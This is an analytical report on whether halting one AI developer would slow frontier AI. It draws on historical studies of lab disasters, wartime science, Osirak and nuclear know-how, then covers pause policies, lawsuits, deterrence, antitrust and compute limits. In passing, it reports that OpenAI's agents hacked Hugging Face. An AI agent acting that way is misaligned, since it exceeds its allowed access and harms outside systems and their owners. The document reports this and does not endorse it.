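Disasters can take away a scientist's equipment and materials but leave the scientist unharmed. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about 100 accidents, crimes and natural disasters that caused no deaths or injuries at research institutions in Europe and North America. They compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere.

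The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and 20 years later their output showed no sign of recovery. The decline in top papers was about twice as large as the decline in ordinary ones. Scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of property were almost unaffected.

The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop, and one of the scientists said the strains could take as long to replace. Scientists who lost only equipment and materials they could buy again published less for two years at most. Some with very old laboratories became more productive, presumably because they got newer equipment.

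*Fire & mice* (Baruffaldi et al., 2020) likewise found the greatest harm among scientists who had no substitute for what they lost. Those scientists also moved into topics new to them, which helped them keep working but did not continue the interrupted project.

Whole departments recover from damage to their facilities more easily than individual scientists do. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared two shocks to universities: the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. As Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out, a department can rebuild and hire other people, while one scientist cannot quickly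 repeat years of work.

The departments also lost more than the world did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found in 2014 that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. This large-scale redeployment added to other people's work in the same fields.

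### What happens when foreign research stops arriving?

The First World War created the opposite situation, in which most scientists kept their jobs and laboratories but lost contact with colleagues on the other side. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the interruption partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

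Scientists soon knew much less about recent work on the other side, and the share of their citations that went to it fell by about 85%. Citations to the other side's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so the researchers think most scientists were unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it for political reasons.

The researchers then compared fields that had relied on the other side's best work with fields that had relied on work from their own country. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

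Scientists who had depended on the other side's most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. The results held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for conditions specific to each side and field.

This is the closest historical test of whether AI developers would slow down if they could no longer learn from a leader. By the earlier formula, a 30% slowdown would delay a capability two years away by almost a year. That slowdown is much smaller than the 80% in the simplest version of Gan's model.

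The 30% could be too low for AI, because German journals still reached America eventually, whereas a developer that has stopped produces nothing new to learn from. The biologists may also have lost some useful foreign work, in which case the biochemists' decline relative to them understates the total loss. But the 30% could also be too high for a single developer. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so losing contact with them was more like losing several leading AI companies than losing one.

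### Can a nuclear weapons programme be stopped?

Nuclear weapons are harder to compare with AI, since much of the physics is public but governments keep weapon designs secret. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor in Iraq, to prevent Iraq from using it to make nuclear weapons. Many people believed this had delayed an Iraqi bomb by years.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a weapon, but it also led Iraq to start its first secret weapons programme. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the international inspections that followed ended the programme.

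Whether the attack caused a delay depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. Its nuclear work had been drifting, and the political momentum towards a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. If the drift would have continued without the attack, the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer. If Iraq would have decided to build one anyway, perhaps because of its war with Iran, the attack delayed the bomb by forcing Iraq onto a slower route. An interruption can therefore add to the remaining work and still bring the result forward, if it makes the people in charge try much harder.

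An interruption can also make later progress harder to see. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike may halt a programme temporarily but push it underground, leaving the attacker with a false sense of security.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the strongest argument that a technology can disappear even though its basic science is public. It argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which would eventually disappear if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors. Nuclear weapons would then be, in an important but qualified sense, "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

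The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much skill the work would take. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article by MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

The Soviet and British atomic bomb programmes took longer than the American one, even though their scientists knew a bomb was possible. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, about three years after starting the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union needed four years from the start of its full-scale effort, despite detailed information from spies. Britain needed almost six years from its decision to build a bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Missing skills were only part of the reason. Both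 countries also had to build factories to produce the nuclear material, and had less money after the war.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that for disarmament to last, a state would have to dismantle the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons, and people would have to change how they think about the weapons.

### Which findings apply to AI?

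The cases differ from frontier AI in how many teams could continue the work, how much they could learn from documents, how hard the physical inputs are to get, and whether customers would pay for the result:

| Field | Rival teams | Written knowledge | Physical inputs | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star scientists' topics | Many small ones | Most results published | Usually affordable | Mostly indirect; grants pay for the work |
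| Damaged laboratories | Many | Results published, but some materials exist in only one place | Self-made items very scarce | Mostly indirect |
| Science in the First World War | Many, on two sides | Most results published, but they arrived late | Usually affordable | Strong in chemistry, weaker elsewhere |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | None within the country | Basic physics public, designs secret | Very scarce and tightly controlled | None for weapons |
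| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Three leading companies, with others months behind | Older methods public, many new ones private | Very expensive, but companies can rent or buy them | Very strong |

The laboratory disasters apply fairly directly to AI. AI chips are costly, but they are standard products that a developer can replace if it has the money and suppliers have stock. A developer's private code, training data and records of failed experiments are harder to replace, like the genetic strains at Santa Cruz. If a court made a company delete them, the company could be far behind for years, even if it was later allowed to resume and rented the same number of chips. Its competitors would still have their own versions, so the frontier delay could be much shorter than the delay to the project.

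The studies of star scientists also support this difference between the project and the field. But the outsiders who filled the gap in biology could start with a modest laboratory, while newcomers to frontier AI need billions of dollars. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. In AI, a company already close behind would probably take over. It could do so much faster than the five years newcomers needed in biology, and strong demand would fund it.

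Merton's warning about reducing the number of teams matters more for AI than for most of biology because so few companies are at the frontier. In the earlier example, losing one of three companies lengthened the average wait for a new method from 14 months to 21. The long lists of simultaneous inventions are therefore more reassuring about well-known problems, which dozens of AI companies are working on, than about ideas only a few can afford to test.

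The wartime evidence applies best if all the leading companies stop, or if they stop publishing and selling access to their models. Open-weight developers would then lose a source of ideas they have used heavily, much as American biochemists did. If only one company stopped, its competitors could still learn from each other's work, and the slowdown would probably be well below 30%.

Iraq's programme is the case least similar to AI development. It had no customers or domestic competitors, and it needed materials that other governments controlled. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a state needs for a bomb, and a state can't rent these as an AI developer can rent computing power. The effect on intent could still apply to governments. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to work as fast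 as they can, but a government that had shown little interest in building its own frontier models might start if another state stopped a developer it relied on.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument does not apply to stopping one AI company, because thousands of people elsewhere would keep using and teaching the same skills. Even if every developer stopped, the skills needed to build better models would fade only if the halt lasted long enough for experienced researchers to forget them or retire without training anyone else.

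## What follows for efforts to delay AI by stopping one developer?

Campaigners, courts and governments can usually pressure one AI company more easily than the whole industry. But in late 2026 the runner-up was only one to four months behind the leader, so stopping the leader alone would probably delay AI only briefly, unless it changed what the other developers did.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

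In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary safety rules that became stricter as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise.

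Anthropic (2026) described several problems with the old rules, including that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were.

Anthropic had also hoped the thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for future models also seemed too difficult for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

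Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model has its risks under control, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise to pause alone for the case where a pause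 would delay the frontier most, but with gaps of one to four months between developers, that case may never arise.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay arguing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic accepted that a company could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. It expected to slow down or pause too if it could verify that other developers at or near the frontier had stopped.

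The evidence supports Anthropic's position on short pauses. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released a model that was nearly as good, so a brief pause by either company would mostly have changed which of them was ahead. A longer stop would also halt that company's research, which could add several months to the delay if its staff and chips stayed idle.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in this conclusion. It published the essay days after reportedly filing for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic could have lost customers and investors by pausing alone, while an industry-wide pause would have kept it among the leading developers.

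Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think the February change broke its commitments. Some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. This makes coordination harder, because a company that expects its competitors to abandon a promise under pressure has less reason to keep its own.

### Could one company's pause persuade the others?

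Critics reply that Anthropic considers only the direct effect of a pause. One proposed that the company stop work on new capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other developers to join. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have suggested that they would stop if others did, so a real pause would test whether they meant it.

The critic's main precedent is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. But governments were reacting to the model's abilities as well as to Anthropic's decision to withhold it, and the company never stopped developing new models.

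Even a small chance of persuading other developers to pause could matter. Suppose a pause by one company delays the frontier by one month and has a 10% chance of leading to a coordinated pause of a year. That chance adds 1.2 months of delay on average, which is more than the direct effect. If the chance is only 1%, it adds about four days, and nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth.

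Competitors have so far shown little sign of following a developer that pauses. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Competitors also kept releasing models around the time of OpenAI's pauses in 2026. Anthropic postponed a training run, but said that no incident had prompted the decision.

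Employees and politicians have been easier to persuade. A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed their letter seven days later in a statement from his office (2026). In September, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, one that outsiders could verify.

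Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month over the risk of human extinction, and that public attention to the subject surged. People in these cases were mostly responding to accidents and warnings, so it isn't clear that a pause would have added much.

A company can probably use a pause as a signal only once. If it pauses and then resumes after nobody follows, people will take its next pause less seriously. The critics who urge Anthropic to take that chance would not bear the consequences if the pause failed.

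### Yudkowsky's case against stopping one company

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to stop the development of more powerful AI altogether, but doesn't think stopping individual companies would help. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one company, competitors would buy the chips that company would have bought, since Nvidia can sell all the chips it makes. Yudkowsky also argues that if one researcher doesn't find the next idea, somebody else will make a different advance a few months later.

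The essay is mainly an argument against violence. Yudkowsky believes that AI much more intelligent than people would kill everyone, and some opponents say that anyone who believed this would have to support violence. He replies that unlawful violence would not prevent the disaster, because the rest of the industry would continue developing AI, and that it would also lose the public's sympathy. He cites evidence that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often.

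Yudkowsky thinks that only law can work and that it has to apply in every country, because a dangerous AI built in one would threaten people in all the others. States would enforce the law by force if necessary, but people could know the rules in advance and avoid punishment by following them.

The evidence on redeployment mostly supports Yudkowsky. Researchers who left Stability AI released a better model within months, and Anthropic rented xAI's Memphis chips when xAI no longer needed them. Yudkowsky also expects that closing 5% of AI research would lengthen the remaining time by less than 5%. Similarly, in the earlier formula with λ at 0.5, losing 5% of the effort delays a capability two years away by about 19 days, while a proportional delay would be about 36 days.

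Violence could also fail because of how governments respond to it. Iraq responded to Israel's attack on its reactor by starting a secret weapons programme, and a government whose AI industry was attacked might likewise give that industry more money, protection and secrecy.

Even if Yudkowsky's argument is right, stopping one developer could be useful for a while. Closing a company might not change where AI is heading, but a delay of a few months could be enough to finish some safety work or negotiate part of an agreement. The law might also not need to apply everywhere at first. A handful of companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an agreement among those countries could limit the supply for most of the world until others built their own factories.

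### What could the lawsuits achieve?

American courts are considering some requests to stop one AI developer and others to stop five. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked for an order to stop the company from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

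OpenAI told Florida that AI rules should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The company would prefer its competitors to face the same rules, but it is also right that those competitors could take over much of its work.

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups rely on a California law against unfair competition and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). In mid-November, Florida's request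 was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

The table shows roughly the most months that a permanent order could delay the frontier. It assumes that OpenAI does 28% of frontier research and that the five companies together do 70%, which is a guess. The runner-up is one month behind if only OpenAI stops, and six months behind if all five do.

| Who has to stop | Nobody takes over the research | Others take over half of it |
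|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| All five companies | 19 | 11 |

Each figure is the gap plus the time the remaining developers would need to bring total research effort back to its old level, assuming their effort triples every year. An order against all five would cause about four times as much delay as an order against OpenAI alone, because it would remove more research and the next developer would be further behind.

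The delay would be shorter if the remaining developers could buy all the chips the five had ordered, and longer if American export rules prevented Chinese companies from buying them. The order would also need to cover new companies, or investors could hire the same researchers and start again under another name.

### Can public criticism slow a company down?

Other critics have tried to damage Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI Anthropic warns about. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed it, but so did people who run other AI companies.

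The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy with a long explanation.

Investors don't seem to have minded the statement much. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of the year, $81 billion would pay for more than four years of compute. The statement may still put off some recruits and customers, but many of them would presumably go to a competitor. The statement could do more to delay AI if it persuaded lawmakers to regulate the whole industry.

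### Could countries deter each other from racing?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had proposed a very different approach a year earlier with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that alone had AI far beyond human ability could dominate the others, or lose control of the AI. Rival states would therefore threaten to disable any project that came too close. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Ideally the threat would deter each side, and nobody would have to carry it out.

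If a state did carry out the threat, the delay might not last. The developer could buy new chips and start again with what its staff knew. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, chipmakers would replace a lost tenth of it in about five weeks, although the developer itself might need much longer to rebuild. Other companies in the same country could carry on in the meantime. The country might also respond as Iraq did, by working harder and in secret. Unless the state that acted also restrained its own companies, it would only help them take the lead.

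A threat could cause a longer delay if every side believed it, since it would cover all of a country's projects and could last for years. Critics doubt that it would be reliable. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that the plan has an "observability problem", because countries can't easily see how close a rival is. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until November.

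Spies might have found out sooner. But a state that relied on poor information could act too late, or start a war over an ordinary project. To avoid such mistakes, rivals would have to let each other inspect their data centres, which would make the arrangement much more like a treaty.

### What would a stop have to cover?

The answer depends on how long a delay people want:

| Delay wanted | What the stop would have to cover |
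|---|---|
| A few weeks | Perhaps only the leading developer |
| Up to about six months | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| A year or two | Also Meta, SpaceX and the main Chinese developers |
| Longer | Also the supply of chips, and probably new research and weights |

If the top three developers pause together, the best open-weight developers may need six or seven months to reach the same level, a rough estimate based on the gap between the two groups. If those developers stop too, investors could fund a new company. Anthropic's founders needed about two years to release their first model, but a new company might be faster now. A longer delay would therefore require control over the chips it needs.

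Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Countries have made similar arrangements for nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

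*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a more limited scheme that starts only when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The model's developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, and the other developers then do the same with their similar models. They resume once they understand the problem, have added safeguards and meet agreed safety thresholds.

Such a scheme could have applied in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking skills in its Astra model. Anthropic and Google would have had to pause similar models too, so OpenAI would have had less reason to fear falling behind. But Alaga and Schuett don't define which models are similar, and companies would have an incentive to interpret "similar" narrowly. They might also disagree about whether a model had failed, given the trouble Anthropic had with its biological tests.

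The scheme also restricts publication. Developers would stop publishing related research during a pause, and they would never release the weights of frontier models, because nobody could restrict access to the weights later. This would make it harder for outsiders to catch up, although they could still use distillation if developers kept selling access to their best models.

Limiting publication would make it harder for independent researchers to study the best models and would give an advantage to companies that already keep their weights private, including Anthropic. Anthropic has called for action against large-scale distillation, but says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

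Yudkowsky's institute proposes controlling the chips instead. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says its draft treaty would gather the expensive chips used for AI in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. The full draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in 2025, would require supervision of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The two servers a company would need to run DeepSeek-R1 have about that much computing power. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

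This plan deals with Yudkowsky's objection to closing individual companies, because competitors couldn't buy the chips and continue. But it would be much harder to agree on, since the US, China and the main chip-producing countries would all have to accept outside supervision of a very profitable industry.

### Would a coordinated pause be legal?

American law may prevent companies from making such an agreement among themselves. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A coordinated pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

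Companies might not be able to defend themselves in an antitrust case by citing safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might take the risks of AI more seriously, but companies would face years of litigation and might have to pay three times the damage.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. It is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement. It is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if they all promise one another to stop. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

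Felstead suggests that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which safety agreements they would allow. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem most cleanly by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. An order against all five defendants in the California lawsuit would presumably work the same way.

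### Could developers cheat, or get by with fewer chips?

Even a legal agreement could fail if one developer secretly kept training. Anthropic warns that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. Each developer would be strongly tempted to continue, because it could take the lead while the others paused.

A very large run is still hard to hide completely. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could probably find the building, but might not be able to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need access to the data centre or a reliable way to monitor the chips. Both would be easier if the chips were in a few known places, as the MIRI draft proposes.

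Better training methods would gradually weaken a limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold a year, then after two and a half years a developer could use the permitted amount to get results that had originally required about ten times as much. After five years, it could get results that had required about a hundred times as much.

Progress would probably be slower than this under a strict limit, because researchers need compute to test new methods. The supervising body could also keep lowering the limit, but that would bring more and more ordinary computing under its control. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better methods. That might slow progress for longer, but governments would find ideas far harder to police than data centres, and would have to decide which areas of ordinary computer science to forbid.

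### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that chips would keep improving during a pause in AI development, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models when it ended. She estimated that chip performance for a given price was doubling every two and a half years, and would be 16 times higher after ten years.

The effect could be larger if companies also kept buying chips. At 2025's growth rate, the available AI compute would triple during a one-year pause. A two-week safety pause would almost entirely avoid this problem. For a long pause, governments could also limit the supply of chips, and let developers return to large training runs in stages.

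Belrose also feared that safety research would suffer, because researchers learn to control more capable models by working with them. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 (make it do what people intend) pretty well. Current models have given researchers more to work on. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause of several months. Belrose's objection would be more serious for a pause of many years, because researchers might learn little about the problems of much stronger systems.

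Belrose expected the least careful researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work illegally. That is a good reason to doubt a long pause in one country. A worldwide pause would prevent some of this, but she opposed that too, because she feared that an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. A fixed end date and divided control might reduce that danger, but would also make the pause easier to abandon.

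### When is a short delay worth having?

A short delay can be very useful to someone with a particular task to finish. OpenAI's September pause, for example, gave the company time to find more flaws in its test environments while giving competitors little time to pull ahead.

A delay in wide availability can also help. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, according to Anthropic, and people couldn't fix them as quickly as it found them. Open-weight models were six or seven months behind on hacking skills in October 2026. Software makers could use those months to fix the flaws before attackers could freely download a similar model.

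The choice is harder when the work would take longer than the developer's lead. Suppose the leader's next model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, which a six-month pause would reduce to 2%. A less careful competitor three months behind is building a similar model with an 8% chance. If the leader doesn't pause, the chance that at least one of the models causes a disaster is 12.6%. If the leader pauses, the competitor finishes first, but that chance falls to 9.8%.

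In this example the pause still helps, because both models would eventually exist and one of them would be safer. But losing the lead could make the competitor's model more dangerous, because the competitor might otherwise have copied the leader's safeguards, or governments might have required them of everyone. If the competitor's risk rises from 8% to more than about 10.8%, the pause does more harm than good.

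Being first would matter even more if the first developer with self-improving AI could gain a permanent advantage. In that case, a pause that hands the lead to a careless developer could be worse than no pause. But a company is a poor judge of whether this argument applies to itself. Felstead notes that each developer may think it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.
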